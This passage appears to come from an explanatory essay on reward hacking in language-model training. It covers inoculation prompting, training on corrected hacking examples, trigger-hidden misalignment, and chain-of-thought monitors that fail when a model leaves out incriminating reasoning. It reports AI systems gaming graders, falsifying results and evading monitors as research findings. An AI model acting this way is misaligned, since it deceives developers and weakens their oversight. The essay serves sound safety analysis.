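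Xiaomi's quality grading also shows that coding needs more than protection from cheating. The company's models could pass genuine tests with code that few people would want to maintain, and a sandbox would not have prevented that. Grading of all kinds took 12.7 percent of the computation for the larger model's reinforcement learning, or about $330,000 of a $2.6 million run.

Neither company reports guarding against reward hacking by weakening the incentive, although a lower bonus rate was the safest remedy in the numerical example when the principal did not know which fault it faced. A weaker incentive also slows honest learning, which gives a developer paying for a large training run to improve a model's abilities an obvious reason to avoid it.

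### Changing the model instead of the measure

Some mitigations fit neither family, because they don't change the score but try to change how the agent responds to it. Incentive theory usually takes the agent's preferences as given, although an employer can choose a different manager. An AI developer can change the model it already has.

Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi collected cases in which its model had begun to hack. In each case, the model reflected on its faulty reasoning, rewrote that step and continued with the task as instructed. Xiaomi then trained on the corrected versions, in which the original mistake was still recognisable. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that this improved the model's alignment but gives no figure.

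Such examples could help by making hacks rarer at the start. If a hack's chance of occurring in a rollout fell from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the share of groups of 16 rollouts that contain it would fall from about 15 percent to 1.6 percent. Prime Intellect's experiments suggest that this would delay a rewarded hack but not prevent it, so developers would still have to correct the grader so that it no longer rewards the hack.

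OpenAI similarly trains its models on many examples of how its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, applies in practice. The aim is for the models to develop judgement that carries over to new situations. If this works, it could help with both faults, because a model disposed to do the job properly would be less likely to neglect unmeasured work or falsify a result.

In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that hacking is allowed, then leaves out that instruction when people use the model. A hack still earns its full reward, but the instruction is meant to change what the model learns from that reward. Similarly, an employee who picks a lock because his employer asked him to test it learns how to pick locks without learning to deceive his employer.

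*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives five versions of a prompt, from most to least permissive. The first asks the model to hack whenever it can, because this will help the developers find weaknesses in their environments. The second tells the model that its only goal is to pass the grading script. The third describes the hacks without approving or condemning them. The fourth forbids them, and the fifth adds that only a dangerously misaligned AI would use them. If a model hacks under the fifth prompt and earns a reward, training reinforces behaviour that the prompt describes as a sign of misalignment, whereas under the first prompt the same hack would be following instructions.

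Inoculation is meant to address the worry that reward hacking may lead to wider misbehaviour, which Anthropic examined in its November 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. It may limit the spread from hacking to other misbehaviour, but it does not make the score more accurate. The developer still pays for rollouts that teach the model to hack instead of solving problems.

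The protection may also depend on the wording of the prompt. A model trained under an unusual instruction might behave well without it only because the situation looks different, and misbehave again when something resembles the training prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment behind such triggers. Testing with only ordinary prompts would not reveal these triggers.

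### What outsiders can check

Companies choose what to disclose and usually run the tests themselves. An omission from a system card does not prove that a company lacks a mitigation, so a count of published mitigations partly reflects what companies are willing to publish. Xiaomi has made its claims easier to examine by releasing its training software, a log of the training run and some of its training environments. OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute and Apollo access to Astra before release, but both tested the model's behaviour, not the training mitigations that produced it.

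A company's account of its own practice can be wrong. OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to keep a model's chain of thought hidden from automated graders, since a model that is penalised for incriminating thoughts may learn to leave them out. The monitor that read the model's reasoning in Lu and colleagues' experiment failed in much this way. Yet OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally shown some graders the chain of thought while training several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the mistake, including the evidence that it had not made those models harder to monitor.
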